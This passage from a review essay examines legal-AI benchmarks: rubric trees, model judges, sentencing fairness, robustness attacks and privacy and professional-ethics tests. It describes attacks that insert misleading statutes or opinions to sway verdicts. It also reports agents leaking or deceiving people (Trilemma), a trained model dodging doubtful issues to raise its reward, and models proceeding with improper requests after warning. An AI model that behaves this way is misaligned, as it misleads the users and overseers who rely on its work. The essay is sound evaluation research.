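Lee and colleagues grade reasoning with a tree. The claim, such as a demand that an insurer pay, is at the top. Below it are the issues the court had to settle, which may divide into smaller ones. For each issue, the tree records what a party argued and whether the court accepted it. In the insurance case, the claim depends on whether the policy covered the death, which depends on whether the event was sudden, fortuitous and external.

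A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, built such trees from 24,406 Korean judgments. The researchers set aside 300 cases for testing and corrected those by hand. The typical case has seven issues. The model under test reads the facts and the claim and predicts the court's order. A model judge then checks, for each issue, whether the answer raised it and whether it reached the court's conclusion. There are ten points:

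- 5 for the right order
- 2 for raising the issues, divided equally among them
- 3 for deciding them as the court did, also divided equally

Suppose the insurance tree has four issues below the claim: coverage and its three conditions. A model raises all four, which earns 2 points, but argues, as o3 did, that the death was external. That makes it wrong about coverage too. It is right that the event was sudden and fortuitous, and those two correct answers earn 0.75 points each, or 1.5 in total. It gets nothing for the order, so it scores 3.5 out of 10. A model that wrote only "The claim is dismissed" would score 5.

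Lee and colleagues chose these weights because they regard the order as the main purpose of the prediction. A lawyer preparing the case would get much more from the answer that scored 3.5. The separate marks for issues are still valuable, since a reader can look at them and ignore the total.

The tree also shows that models were much less likely to decide an issue correctly if they had missed all the smaller issues below it or decided one of them wrongly. The best of twelve models, GPT-4.1, scored 5.71 out of 10. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the score is weak evidence of how well the best current models would do.

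Lee and colleagues then used the scores as a reward for training a small model, Gemma 3 4B. The trained model reached the right order more often and decided more issues correctly, but it raised fewer of them. They think it learned to avoid doubtful issues, because a wrong decision on a small issue does more damage higher up the tree than leaving the issue out. A lawyer most wants to hear about the doubtful issues. Giving the model relevant statutes and cases had a smaller effect but improved all three parts of the score.

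### Whether model judges can mark legal reasoning

Rubrics this long are expensive for lawyers to apply. Lee and colleagues paid seven lawyers about $187 an hour to mark 44 answers twice, which took 12.8 hours and cost about $27 per marking. Chen, Li and colleagues tested 18 models on 649 questions, which produced 11,682 answers. At the rate in the Korean study by Lee and colleagues, having a lawyer read each answer once would have cost more than $300,000. A model judge is cheaper and can mark them all overnight, then repeat the work whenever a new model comes out.

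Supporters of model judges can also point to fairly good agreement with lawyers. Chen, Li and colleagues simplified the judge's task by having experts write 12,337 criteria that each ask for only one thing, which the judge marks yes or no. Three legal experts marked six models' answers to 50 of the questions. The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, gave the same verdict as an expert on 79.4% of the criteria. Cohen's kappa was 0.589, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

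That is moderate agreement. The average question has 19 criteria, so the judge and the expert would differ on about four of them per answer, which could easily change the verdict on an answer that has to meet every criterion. Many of the differences cancel out in the total marks for a whole benchmark, and the judge ordered 90% of model pairs the same way as the experts did.

Critics of model judges can point to the Polish exam. Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the three written judgments, the official marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

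| Model that wrote the judgment | Committee, total out of 100 | GPT-4o, total out of 100 | Committee, legal provisions out of 30 | GPT-4o, legal provisions out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o passed three papers that the committee failed. It agreed with the committee fairly well on style and language. The committee members admitted that the drafts had looked convincing to them too at first, and that they found the faults only on closer reading.

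This evidence comes from one exam question and three answers, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The committee marked the answers after the real exam, so it probably knew that machines had written them and may have been stricter as a result. But a zero for legal provisions is hard to explain by strictness alone, because some of the cited articles do not exist.

For the Polish study's criterion on legal provisions, GPT-4o had to decide whether the judgment used "existing, necessary and applicable laws", which requires knowing the law or comparing the whole text closely with the official analysis. In the car example, Qwen only had to check whether the answer said that the lien comes first. Hu and colleagues' objection that weak legal reasoners make poor judges therefore applies much more strongly to criteria like the Polish one.

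Narrow criteria do not remove the problem completely. In Lee and colleagues' study, two groups of lawyers marked the same answers issue by issue, and their scores had an agreement of 0.87 on a scale similar to kappa's. Agreement with the lawyers was between 0.62 and 0.74 for the GPT and Gemini models that served as judges, but only 0.53 and 0.20 for two smaller versions of Gemma 3, Google's open model. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely missed an issue that the lawyers had found in an answer, but it often gave credit where they gave none. It accepted legal concepts that were similar to the right one but different in law. This is a serious weakness, since a test of legal reasoning should catch confusion between similar concepts.

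Using several model judges does not rule out errors that the judges share. Pires, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Magis-Bench*, had four leading models mark answers to 74 questions from Brazilian exams for judges. The four ranked 23 models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1, and leaving out any one judge moved no model by more than two places. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one company's judge. But no human marked any of the answers, and Pires and colleagues warn that the judges may all favor long or formal writing or miss the same subtle errors of law.

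Figures from Chen, Li and colleagues support that warning. When they replaced Qwen with three other model judges in turn, each ranked about 99% of model pairs in the same order as Qwen did. Agreement with human experts was 90%. The judges agree with one another more than with lawyers, so a second model judge is a poor substitute for a lawyer.

The lawyers' marks may be imperfect too. Chen, Li and colleagues paid each expert about $1.50 per question to mark six answers, or 25 cents an answer, compared with about $27 in the Korean study. Pay differs between the two countries, but an expert paid 25 cents an answer probably did not spend nearly nine minutes on it, as the Korean lawyers did. Hurried marking may therefore explain some of the experts' disagreement with Qwen.

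A judge can also be good at marking one legal task and bad at marking another. Before choosing a judge for PLawBench, Shi and colleagues compared three candidates with human experts on at least a tenth of the questions in each area of law. GPT-5.1's marks correlated with the experts' at 0.81 on case analyses but only 0.47 on consultations. Gemini 3.0 Pro's correlations were 0.81 and 0.86, so they chose it.

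The case for model judges is therefore strongest for comparing models on narrow criteria, and weakest when a law firm or court wants to know whether a model is good enough to rely on, because then the level of the score matters as well as the order. Marking a sample by hand and subtracting the judge's average error from its scores would not have worked in the Polish exam, because the error varied too much between papers. GPT-4o scored the best paper 51 points too high, the second 60 and the worst 77.

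## Trustworthiness: fairness, robustness and safety

Scores for a model's results and arguments do not cover its trustworthiness. Hu and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a set of limits on how a model may do its task, but they do not define the individual limits.

Fairness requires that a feature the law treats as irrelevant, such as the defendant's religion, does not change the model's result. Robustness requires that other irrelevant changes, such as a typing error or a bystander's opinion, do not change it either. The two overlap, but reacting to religion harms the same people every time, whereas the harm from reacting to typing errors falls more or less at random. Safety in legal work includes limiting the harm from failures, but also requires the model to decline requests it should not fulfil, such as helping a lawyer hide a conflict of interest.

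*Loose Lips* (2026) uses Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which sharing information is a violation when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. A solicitor may pass a client's diagnosis to the client's barrister but not to the other side, so a filter that blocks medical terms would be a poor safeguard. According to *Loose Lips*, earlier research shows that models both share information they should not and withhold information the task needs.

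The survey's two datasets on AI ethics are JudiFair, for fairness, and J&H, for robustness. Yiran Hu is the first author of the survey and of the papers on both datasets, so the survey is not an independent assessment of either.

### How JudiFair works

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tests language models by having them sentence the defendants in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. It varies the cases by 65 labels, features that should not affect the sentence. Of these, 25 concern the crime and the people involved, such as the defendant's sex or savings, and 40 concern procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The labels have 161 possible values in total, so the dataset, JudiFair, contains 1,100 × 161 = 177,100 variants.

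To test a label, the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Defendant is female" and left the rest of the case unchanged. They submitted each version separately so the model could not compare them. The model had to act as a judge and return only the crime, the verdict and the sentence in months. They left out cases in which the label is legally relevant, such as bribery cases when the label is the defendant's occupation.

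Inconsistency, one of the three measures, is the share of judgments in which the model's answer changes when a label, such as the defendant's sex, changes. It is averaged over all labels, with more weight for labels tested on more judgments. For example, if changing the defendant's sex alters the sentence in 120 of 1,000 judgments (12%) and changing the occupation alters it in 120 of 600 (20%), the weighted average is 240/1,600, or 15%.

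Bias means the changes tend to go in one direction. The researchers estimate it with a regression that compares each judgment only with other versions of itself. The regression uses the logarithm of the sentence length, so a coefficient of −0.10 means a sentence about 10% shorter.

Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's predicted sentences are further from the court's real sentences for one group than for another, whether they are too long or too short.

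The measures can disagree. Suppose the court imposed 60 months in each of two cases, and four hypothetical models each sentence a male and a female version of both defendants.

| Model | Men (months) | Women (months) | Inconsistency | Bias | Average error, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60, 60 | 66, 54 | 100% | None | 0 / 6 |
| D | 66, 66 | 54, 54 | 100% | Women get 12 months less | 6 / 6 |
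| E | 60, 60 | 54, 54 | 100% | Women get 6 months less | 0 / 6 |
| F | 90, 90 | 90, 90 | 0% | None | 30 / 30 |

Model C is accurate for men but makes errors in both directions for women. These errors cancel out, so the model has imbalanced inaccuracy without bias. Model D is biased, but its errors are equally large for both sexes.

The researchers compare 96 label values with a reference value. At a significance threshold of 10%, about ten of these comparisons would seem to show significant bias even if the model were perfectly fair. They therefore calculate how often luck alone would produce at least as many significant results as they found. Luck would produce twelve or more about a quarter of the time, and 30 or more practically never.

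### Results by model

Hu, Xue and colleagues ran 15 models released between January 2024 and January 2025, all at temperature zero. These are the results for ten of them.

| Model | Inconsistency (%) | Biased labels (of 65) | Labels with uneven errors (of 65) | Average error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 17.3 | 39 | 25 | 48.0 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | 10.2 | 33 | 31 | 57.1 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 13.4 | 30 | 35 | 56.1 |
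| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.0 | 30 | 29 | 61.8 |
| GLM 4 | 14.2 | 27 | 19 | 60.2 |
| GLM 4 Flash | 7.5 | 26 | 18 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.4 | 26 | 16 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 55.1 | 22 | 9 | 46.3 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 18.6 | 19 | 18 | 69.7 |
| LFM 40B | 58.8 | 12 | 15 | 111.1 |

Fourteen of the 15 models had more biased labels than chance would explain, and fourteen had significantly uneven errors. The number of biased labels doesn't measure how much the bias would change a defendant's sentence. GLM 4's sentences were about 5% shorter for defendants without savings than for those with a million yuan, a difference of roughly three months on a five-year sentence. With GLM 4 Flash the gap was 11%. Women's sentences were 3% shorter than men's with GLM 4 and 4% shorter with Qwen2.5 72B, but 6% longer with GLM 4 Flash.

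These gaps are small next to the models' general inaccuracy. On average, the models' predictions missed the court's sentence by 65 months, or 219% of the actual sentence. A predicted sentence cannot be more than 100% too short, so the largest percentage errors must have been predictions that were far too long.

LFM 40B has the fewest biased labels of any model in the table, but its randomness probably hides its bias. It changed its answer in 59% of cases, and its predictions missed the actual sentence by more than nine years on average. Similarly, raising the temperature cut Phi 4's biased labels from 39 to 12 but increased its inconsistency from 17% to about 77%. A court choosing between models should therefore look at the size of each bias and its margin of error rather than the number of statistically significant biases.

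Hu, Xue and colleagues also found more bias in more accurate models. They suggest models that learn the patterns in real judgments also learn the prejudices in them. This is plausible, but more accurate models may also be less erratic, which would make their biases easier to detect.

Some of the labels are doubtful too. A defendant's sex should plainly not matter, but court level, one of the labels with the most bias, is related to the seriousness of the case. Because higher courts try more serious cases, a model that gives a longer sentence in a higher court is drawing a poor inference from a real pattern. Other inserted details would never appear in a judgment. For example, GLM 4's sentences were about 7% longer when the text stated that the judge had no savings. That is a failure of robustness, but it doesn't disadvantage any group of defendants.

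JudiFair cannot show whether a model is more or less biased than the judge it would assist, because no human judges sentenced the altered cases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that models were modestly fairer than humans on some biases, but had an elevated tendency to regard victims as more moral. Results also varied between models and between runs.

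### Consistent but biased, and equally wrong for everyone

JudiFair measures inconsistency across altered requests. A model that always gave women sentences 10% shorter than men's, and gave the same sentence each time a judge repeated a request, would score perfectly for consistency over repeated runs but very badly on JudiFair. Repeated runs alone would never reveal this bias, since every run contains it. Reporting only that a model is "consistent" leaves out which kind of consistency was measured.

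Model F in the table of imaginary models is the opposite case. It gives everyone 90 months, so JudiFair finds no inconsistency, bias or imbalance, even though the model adds two and a half years to every sentence. A model that convicts every defendant would pass in the same way. This worry is realistic, because *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) found that several existing methods lean heavily towards guilty verdicts. Adding a simulated defence lawyer reduced the share of innocent defendants convicted, to 21.43% on one dataset. Varying the strength of the defence traded fairness against accuracy. Fairness between groups is only part of what a defendant is owed, so a fairness score means little without an accuracy score.

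Accuracy is also a flawed measure of fairness here, because JudiFair measures errors against the court's real sentence. If courts are harsher on a group, a model that treats the group equally will look less accurate for its members, and the measure of imbalanced inaccuracy would penalize the model for correcting the disparity.

### J&H: false law at each step of a syllogism

*J&H* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether misleading legal material could lead a model away from the right answer. Each question gives the facts of a Chinese criminal case and lists the correct crime with three others that lawyers easily confuse with it. In one example, a factory worker breaks safety rules and a conveyor belt catches fire. The correct crime is negligently causing a serious accident, and one of the wrong options is arson.

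The researchers attacked each part of the syllogism. They attacked the major premise (the rule) by giving the statute on arson as a reference, or by asking whether the defendant had committed arson "or other crime". They attacked the minor premise (the facts) by replacing words with legal synonyms, adding the legal elements of arson to the end of the case, or adding "It's a dark night, a perfect time for murder." They attacked the conclusion by adding that somebody thought the defendant had committed arson, or that the defendant had done so before.

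They measured the effect as a drop ratio, the share of the original accuracy lost after the attack. Baichuan2, a Chinese model, fell from 77.7% to 62.7% when the text included a judge's opinion, a drop ratio of 19%. The table gives the five models' average drop ratio on one of the two datasets, calculated from the published figures.

| Part attacked | Inserted text | Average drop (%) |
|---|---|---|
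| Major premise | Statute on a similar crime | 12 |
| Major premise | Question that names a similar crime | 20 |
| Minor premise | Legal synonyms | 7 |
| Minor premise | Legal elements of a similar crime | 21 |
| Minor premise | The dark night | 2 |
| Conclusion | An earlier similar crime | 12 |
| Conclusion | A pupil's opinion | 18 |
| Conclusion | A judge's or lawyer's opinion | 28 to 31 |

The most damaging attack for four of the five models targeted the conclusion stage, while false elements in the facts did more damage to Baichuan2. J&H infers that the models reason poorly.

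The drops suggest a more specific explanation for some models. Farui, a model built for Chinese law, lost 12% after a pupil's opinion but 35% after a judge's, so it was probably deferring to authority. LLaMA3 lost 38% after a pupil's opinion and 44% after a judge's, so it was easily swayed almost regardless of who gave the opinion. Either tendency is dangerous in litigation, where every filing from the other side contains its lawyer's opinion.

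Attacks that add elements of another crime to the facts are a less convincing test of robustness. If the text says that the worker meant to start the fire, a model that switches to arson may be reading the new facts correctly. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) addresses this by separating two kinds of change. Some change which statute should apply, so the model must change its answer. Others, such as a fabricated authority or a demand for a particular verdict, should not affect the answer. Testing both kinds catches a model that ignores every change, which would score perfectly if tested only on the second kind.

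*OpenExempt* (2026), a benchmark on which of a debtor's assets the law protects, also separates the causes of error. It adds irrelevant facts to one set of questions, unsupported opinions to another and both to a third, and compares each set with a version without the additions.

### How far the J&H remedies helped

J&H tested three remedies: supplying the statute closest to the facts, telling the model to reason step by step through the four elements of a crime, and showing it two typical cases. The published figures cover only the attacks that added false elements to the facts. These are the drops for the elements taken from statutes.

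| Model | No remedy (%) | Closest statute (%) | Step by step (%) | Two cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 31.3 | 15.8 | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| ChatGLM3 | 12.3 | 5.4 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| LLaMA3 | 36.7 | 12.6 | 33.7 | 33.1 |
| Farui | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 27.3 |

Supplying a statute helped every model, though it barely helped Farui. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference and was harmful in two instances. The typical cases nearly eliminated Baichuan2's drop but more than doubled Farui's. These results don't show whether the remedies would protect the conclusion, where the models were weakest. All five models are old (the best known is GPT-3.5), so the drops are weak evidence about current models.

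### A model that knows privacy law and leaks a secret

*SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test of legal knowledge than LexEval's privacy questions. Its 24,860 multiple-choice questions draw on the law of mainland China and Hong Kong and range from threats to life to animal welfare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 80.5%, the average of 20 models was 68.8%, and privacy was one of the topics on which models did best. Language models wrote many of the questions, and human reviewers who checked samples found 89.8% correct, so even a perfect model might not get far above 90%. The test also counts a refusal as an error, although refusing is sometimes the safest response.

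Models can break a rule even when they understand it. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents had instructions not to disclose personal information, such as one person's wish not to be paired with a colleague called Bob. The agents usually reasoned correctly at the start of a run about what to keep private, yet 41 of 135 revealed this preference, usually to explain why they could not take on a particular task. Instructions that protected the preference better also led the agents to deceive people more, which a test of privacy alone would have missed.

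Labelling a secret may not be enough to stop agents from leaking it either. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) includes 44 cases in which the sensitive item carries a warning such as "confidential". Only three of ten agents leaked less in these cases than in the rest. The comparison is rough because the 44 cases involve different secrets.

Neither of these tests is about law, but *AgentLeak* (2026) has 250 legal scenarios whose protected information includes settlement amounts, lawyers' working papers and lawyer-client communications. Disclosing such communications even once can end their legal protection. *AgentLeak* appeared in February 2026, a month after Hu and colleagues wrote that privacy was largely unexplored in legal benchmarks, so their criticism is out of date on that point.

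### Refusing to break professional rules

A model can help lawyers break their codes of conduct without producing anything that looks dangerous. *TRIDENT* (2025) turned violations of professional codes in law, medicine and finance into more than 2,600 requests, to test whether models recognise and refuse them. The legal requests are based on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. A model that refused every request would score perfectly on such a test.

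*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 3,433 improper requests with a legitimate one set in the same situation. The requests come from 15 Russian codes, and 435 of them concern advocates or notaries. For example, a lawyer might ask for a client statement that lumps together items the code requires to appear separately, and the legitimate request might ask for the itemised version.

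The researchers tested 14 models on 279 of the pairs, and 67% of the answers to the improper requests broke the code. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, 15%. It refused 187 of the 279 improper requests and only seven of their legitimate twins. Warnings were a poor sign of compliance, since 400 of the 551 answers that carried a warning but no refusal still contained the improper content.

Models handled confidentiality much better than other duties. Their answers respected it in 61% of cases, mostly by completing the work without breaking the rule, but they respected rules on conflicts of interest in only 25%. Anichkov and colleagues suggest that general safety training covers private information but not duties specific to a profession. The weaker models were also worse at following duties to act than prohibitions, perhaps because leaving something out looks like ordinary editing.

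A model judge marked these answers, and its marks closely matched those of human specialists. When the researchers swapped the relevant clause for one from another profession's code, 91% of the judge's findings of a breach disappeared, so those findings depended on the rule and not just on suspicious wording. Anichkov and colleagues accept that their ranking mostly measures how readily a model declines, which is narrower than ethical conduct. They also report no separate result for lawyers.

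### Testing trustworthiness apart from the task

Fairness and robustness can only be tested on a particular task. JudiFair looks for bias by comparing two sentences for the same crime, and J&H compares accuracy before and after an attack. The results therefore apply only to the task tested. A model that sentences men and women alike might still give women worse advice about dismissal from a job, and JudiFair would not detect this because it contains only criminal cases from China.

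A tester can check in advance whether a model knows the rules, and a model that does not know what a conflict of interest is will probably not spot one. A law firm can also check which files a model will receive, since the model cannot leak confidential information it was never given. But the agents in Trilemma reasoned correctly and then leaked information under pressure from the task itself, a kind of pressure that a written exam does not create.

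When Anichkov and colleagues switched on step-by-step reasoning in two Qwen models, the share of improper requests handled without breaking the code fell from 64% to 42% in one and from 71% to 53% in the other. The models refused half as many requests, and they often noticed the problem and warned about it but went ahead anyway. A law firm should therefore test a model with the settings it will use.

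Testing trustworthiness during a task doesn't necessarily measure the quality of the work. TenetBench checks whether a draft breaks the code but not whether it is competent, and JudiFair compares the model's sentence in months with the court's but doesn't require reasons. None of these tests grades a full legal answer for quality and also checks it for bias, leaks and breaches of professional duty.

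Hu and colleagues say that legal benchmarks largely ignore toxicity, meaning abusive or degrading language, and none of the later tests covers it. Fairness outside criminal sentencing is almost as neglected. The survey does list FairLex, which covers four jurisdictions and five protected attributes, but this 2022 benchmark predates the chatbots people now ask for legal advice.

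## Do separate scores show whether a model is reliable?

A law firm that collects the published results for one model ends up with a list: a score for finding cases, one for exam questions, perhaps another for fairness. Critics hold that no such list shows whether the firm can rely on the model. Hu and colleagues write that a single task "cannot fully evaluate" how models perform in real legal settings. They do not set out the steps of their argument, but it needs three premises:

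1. Legal work needs several abilities in the same matter.
2. Scores from separate datasets do not fix how often all of those abilities succeed together.
3. Reliability in legal work depends on that joint success.

If all three are true, separate scores do not measure reliability.

### Several abilities in one matter

The German exam cases that Zubaer and colleagues used show how much work one legal matter can require. The facts of a case mention about four statutory provisions on average, while the official solution cites 52. The official solutions average about 7,000 words, and a typical one draws on twelve law books. A typical case raises eight topics, and the candidate has to notice each one, find the rule, apply it to the facts and fit the result into one opinion.

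Law teachers wrote these cases to prepare students for an exam, and ordinary matters are often simpler. Some legal work needs little more than one ability. For example, a firm may need a model to find which of its 10,000 leases contain an audit clause. The model's score on a sample of those leases is almost direct evidence of how well it will do. So the premise is true of advice, opinions and most drafting, but not of every legal tool.

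### How often all the steps succeed

Suppose advising a dismissed worker takes three steps: finding the current rule, applying it to the dates and explaining what to do next. A model scores 90% on a separate test of each step, then advises 100 workers. If it does as well as on the tests, it gets ten cases wrong at each step.

Suppose a model advises 100 workers, gets each of three steps right for 90 of them, and gives sound advice only when all three steps are right. If all the failures affect the same ten workers, the other 90 get sound advice. If no worker is affected by more than one failure, only 70 do. If failures at the three steps are independent, the expected share is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. The three test scores are the same in every case, so they don't show how many workers get sound advice.

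For n steps with success rates p₁ to pₙ, the general limits are:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ share of matters in which every step succeeds ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The upper limit holds because a model cannot get every step right more often than it gets its weakest step right. The lower limit assumes that no two failures fall on the same matter, so the total share of failed matters is the sum of the failure rates. These limits are the Fréchet inequalities. Separate scores cannot narrow them, because failures can be distributed to reach either limit, whatever the scores are.

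| Steps | Success on each step (%) | Lowest joint success (%) | If failures are independent (%) | Highest joint success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 80 | 81.0 | 90 |
| 3 | 90 | 70 | 72.9 | 90 |
| 8 | 90 | 20 | 43.0 | 90 |
| 8 | 99 | 92 | 92.3 | 99 |
| 20 | 95 | 0 | 35.8 | 95 |

A typical German case has eight topics. If a model scores 90% on each of eight steps, it could get all eight right in anywhere from 20% to 90% of cases. At 99% per step, the range narrows to between 92% and 99%, so the critics' premise becomes weaker as models approach perfection. To guarantee 95% joint success over eight steps, a model would need to average about 99.4% on each. The best score on LegalBench in October 2026 was below 89%.

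Multiplying the scores together assumes that failures are independent, which is a fairly pessimistic assumption about how they overlap. When there are few steps or the scores are very high, independent failures rarely coincide, so the result is close to the lowest possible figure.

Joint success is also different from a correct final answer, because a model can get the answer right despite a wrong step. A test that marks only the final answer could therefore give a model a higher score than it would get on its weakest step.

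### Steps that go right alone and wrong together

The limits assume that a model performs as well on a step inside a matter as it does on that step in a test. Research outside law suggests that it often performs worse. *AgentCoMa* (2025) is a benchmark of tasks that each combine one step of common sense with one step of arithmetic. On average, models solved both steps for 80% of the tasks when they received the steps as separate questions, but they solved only 51% of the complete tasks. The 80% already excludes every task on which a model failed either step, so overlap between failures cannot explain the drop, and something about the complete task must be harder than its parts.

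Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, looked for this gap in mathematics. They had a strong model break 354 problems into intermediate steps with known answers. Six other models then tried each step alone. They also tried the whole problem with no help, with a list of the steps, and with the steps and their answers. Each model had eight attempts at each task, and one correct attempt counted as success.

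Each model solved every step it was given alone but never solved the whole problem, even when given all the intermediate answers, on 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model. The range fell to 24% to 37% when the researchers removed problems with apparent grading errors. On one problem, Qwen3-8B, a small model, solved both steps in all eight attempts, then failed the whole problem eight times when given both answers. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts.

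These shares overstate how common the gap is in ordinary mathematics, because the researchers chose problems that a small model had failed as a whole despite solving the steps. They also did not test the last step separately, since it joins the earlier results and its answer is practically the answer to the problem. Some of the failures may therefore have happened because the models could not do that step. This matters to lawyers because the joining step in legal work is often the advice itself, and single-task benchmarks leave it out too.

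There is less evidence from legal tasks, but it points the same way. Models in PLawBench, the Chinese test by Shi and colleagues, reasoned worse when they had to take the steps in the right order. Supplying the statutes did little to improve the German opinions, so most of the shortfall there had other causes. If models do perform worse on steps within a matter, their chance of getting every step right could be lower than even the lowest figure in the table.

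### Who checks the work

How much joint success matters for reliability depends on who checks the model's work. A lawyer who uses a model to find precedents, then reads each one and writes the argument personally, needs the model to succeed at only one step. Khan had nobody to check the steps, so all of them had to be right. Joint success matters most for members of the public like him.

Joint success is only part of reliability, which also includes consistency, warning of likely failures and limiting the harm they do. Suppose that one model gets every step right in 85 of 100 matters and gives no warning about the other 15. A second model succeeds in only 75, but it warns the user in 20 of its 25 failures. The second model gives bad advice without warning in five matters, and the first does so in 15. A firm that can send the flagged matters to a lawyer should prefer the second.

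The critics are right that a list of separate scores does not establish reliability, but a measure of joint success would not fully establish it either. The arithmetic also applies to Hu and colleagues' three dimensions. They use LexEval, LegalBench and JudiFair as examples for accuracy, reasoning and trustworthiness, and these benchmarks contain different items. A model that passed 90% of the items on each might satisfy all three requirements together in as few as 70% of matters.

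### One ability behind all the scores

Separate scores might still be good evidence of reliability, even if they don't determine it exactly. If one general ability drives performance on every task, a model that does well on exam questions will also do well at giving advice, and a firm can use the exam questions as a cheaper test. This is the most serious objection to the critics, and a good deal of research supports it.

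The usual method is to collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and measure how much of the variation a single number per model can reproduce. If it could reproduce 100%, one benchmark would be enough to rank the models on all the others. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one such number, or factor, explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) gives almost 70%, although the analysis could detect up to three factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two earlier studies. In one, a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation. The other, which covered 29 models, found three factors instead.

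Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared models' rankings on pairs of benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. In law, Zubaer and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.85 between 29 models' marks for German legal opinions and their scores on an index of general capability.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing strong models with weak ones, as in the German recitation test. Epoch AI warns that comparing models with a wide range of release dates has the same effect.

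Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why scores on different tasks move together. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies all the tasks, so a developer who improves it improves every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. The two worlds produce similar scores, but in the contingent one a developer could train a model on exam questions and raise only its exam score.

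Epoch AI's analysis gives slight support to the contingent view. The general factor accounted for about half the variation, and a second, borderline factor separated models good at acting as agents from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at the agent end, which matches the company's focus on coding agents. Epoch AI does not treat this as strong evidence.

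Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor's share of the variation in scores on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% after developers began releasing models specialised in reasoning. The second figure comes from only four models, which can differ in at most three independent ways, so one factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer calls the results provisional, and they are too weak to show that the general factor is breaking up.

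Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed far more data, from over 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. They also found a strong general factor, along with smaller factors for the individual benchmarks. Ranking the models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard average changed the overall order little (rank correlation 0.86), and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one of the models in the top 1% stayed in that group. Many of the models are adapted from a few originals, so the result may not apply to the leading commercial models. If it does, a general score can separate good models from poor ones but cannot identify the best, which buyers usually want to know.

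### LegalScope: the same models on exams and cases

*LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection in law by giving the same 28 models, some in more than one setting, two kinds of work. One part has 861 exam questions, of which 603 are American, 94 Chinese, 86 British and 78 Australian. A model judge scores each answer from 0 to 4 points against a reference answer.

The other part comes from 56 Chinese judgments with the names removed. The researchers split them into 138 legal issues and wrote two prompts for each, asking the model to support the court's decision in one and oppose it in the other, so a model cannot do well just by guessing who won. It has to write two paragraphs, use only the supplied facts and choose the legal authorities itself. The judge gives 0 to 4 points each for the relevance of the cited law, for keeping to the assigned side and the supplied facts,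 and for the validity of the argument. Han and colleagues convert all the scores to a scale of 0 to 100.

In one prompt, a patient challenged the expert appraisal in a medical malpractice case, and the model had to defend the court's refusal to order another one. Qwen3 235B, a Chinese model, cited the relevant rule but also described how the appraisers had examined emergency records and electrocardiograms, details that were not in the prompt. It got 4 points for the citation, 1 for keeping to the supplied facts and 3 for the argument. Few multiple-choice questions would give a model the chance to add unsupported facts like these.

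Across the 28 entries, exam scores and case scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.817, which measures how close the scores come to a straight line, and a rank correlation of 0.708. Exam scores therefore predict case scores, and defenders of separate tests can fairly cite this result. With so few entries, however, the uncertainty is wide, with intervals of 0.56 to 0.93 for the Pearson correlation and 0.40 to 0.89 for the rank correlation.

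The correlation also depends heavily on the weakest model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, which scored 46 on the exams and 32 on the cases, far below the rest. Without it, the Pearson correlation calculated from the published scores falls to about 0.72. Among the eleven entries that scored above 75 on the exams, the correlation is only about 0.18. Eleven entries are too few for an exact figure, but exam scores were clearly of little help in choosing among them.

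Han and colleagues also compared pairs of related models to see whether a gain on exams carried over to cases. The table adds the differences in the human reviewers' scores, calculated from the published averages. The reviewers marked 80 exam questions, and two practising Chinese lawyers marked ten case prompts.

| Comparison | Exams, model judge | Cases, model judge | Exams, human reviewers | Cases, lawyers |
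|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 High over GPT-5.5 Medium | +8.3 | +1.8 | +9.1 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 over DeepSeek V3.2 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −8.0 |
| Grok 4.5 over Grok 4.3 | 0.0 | +10.2 | +2.2 | +2.1 |

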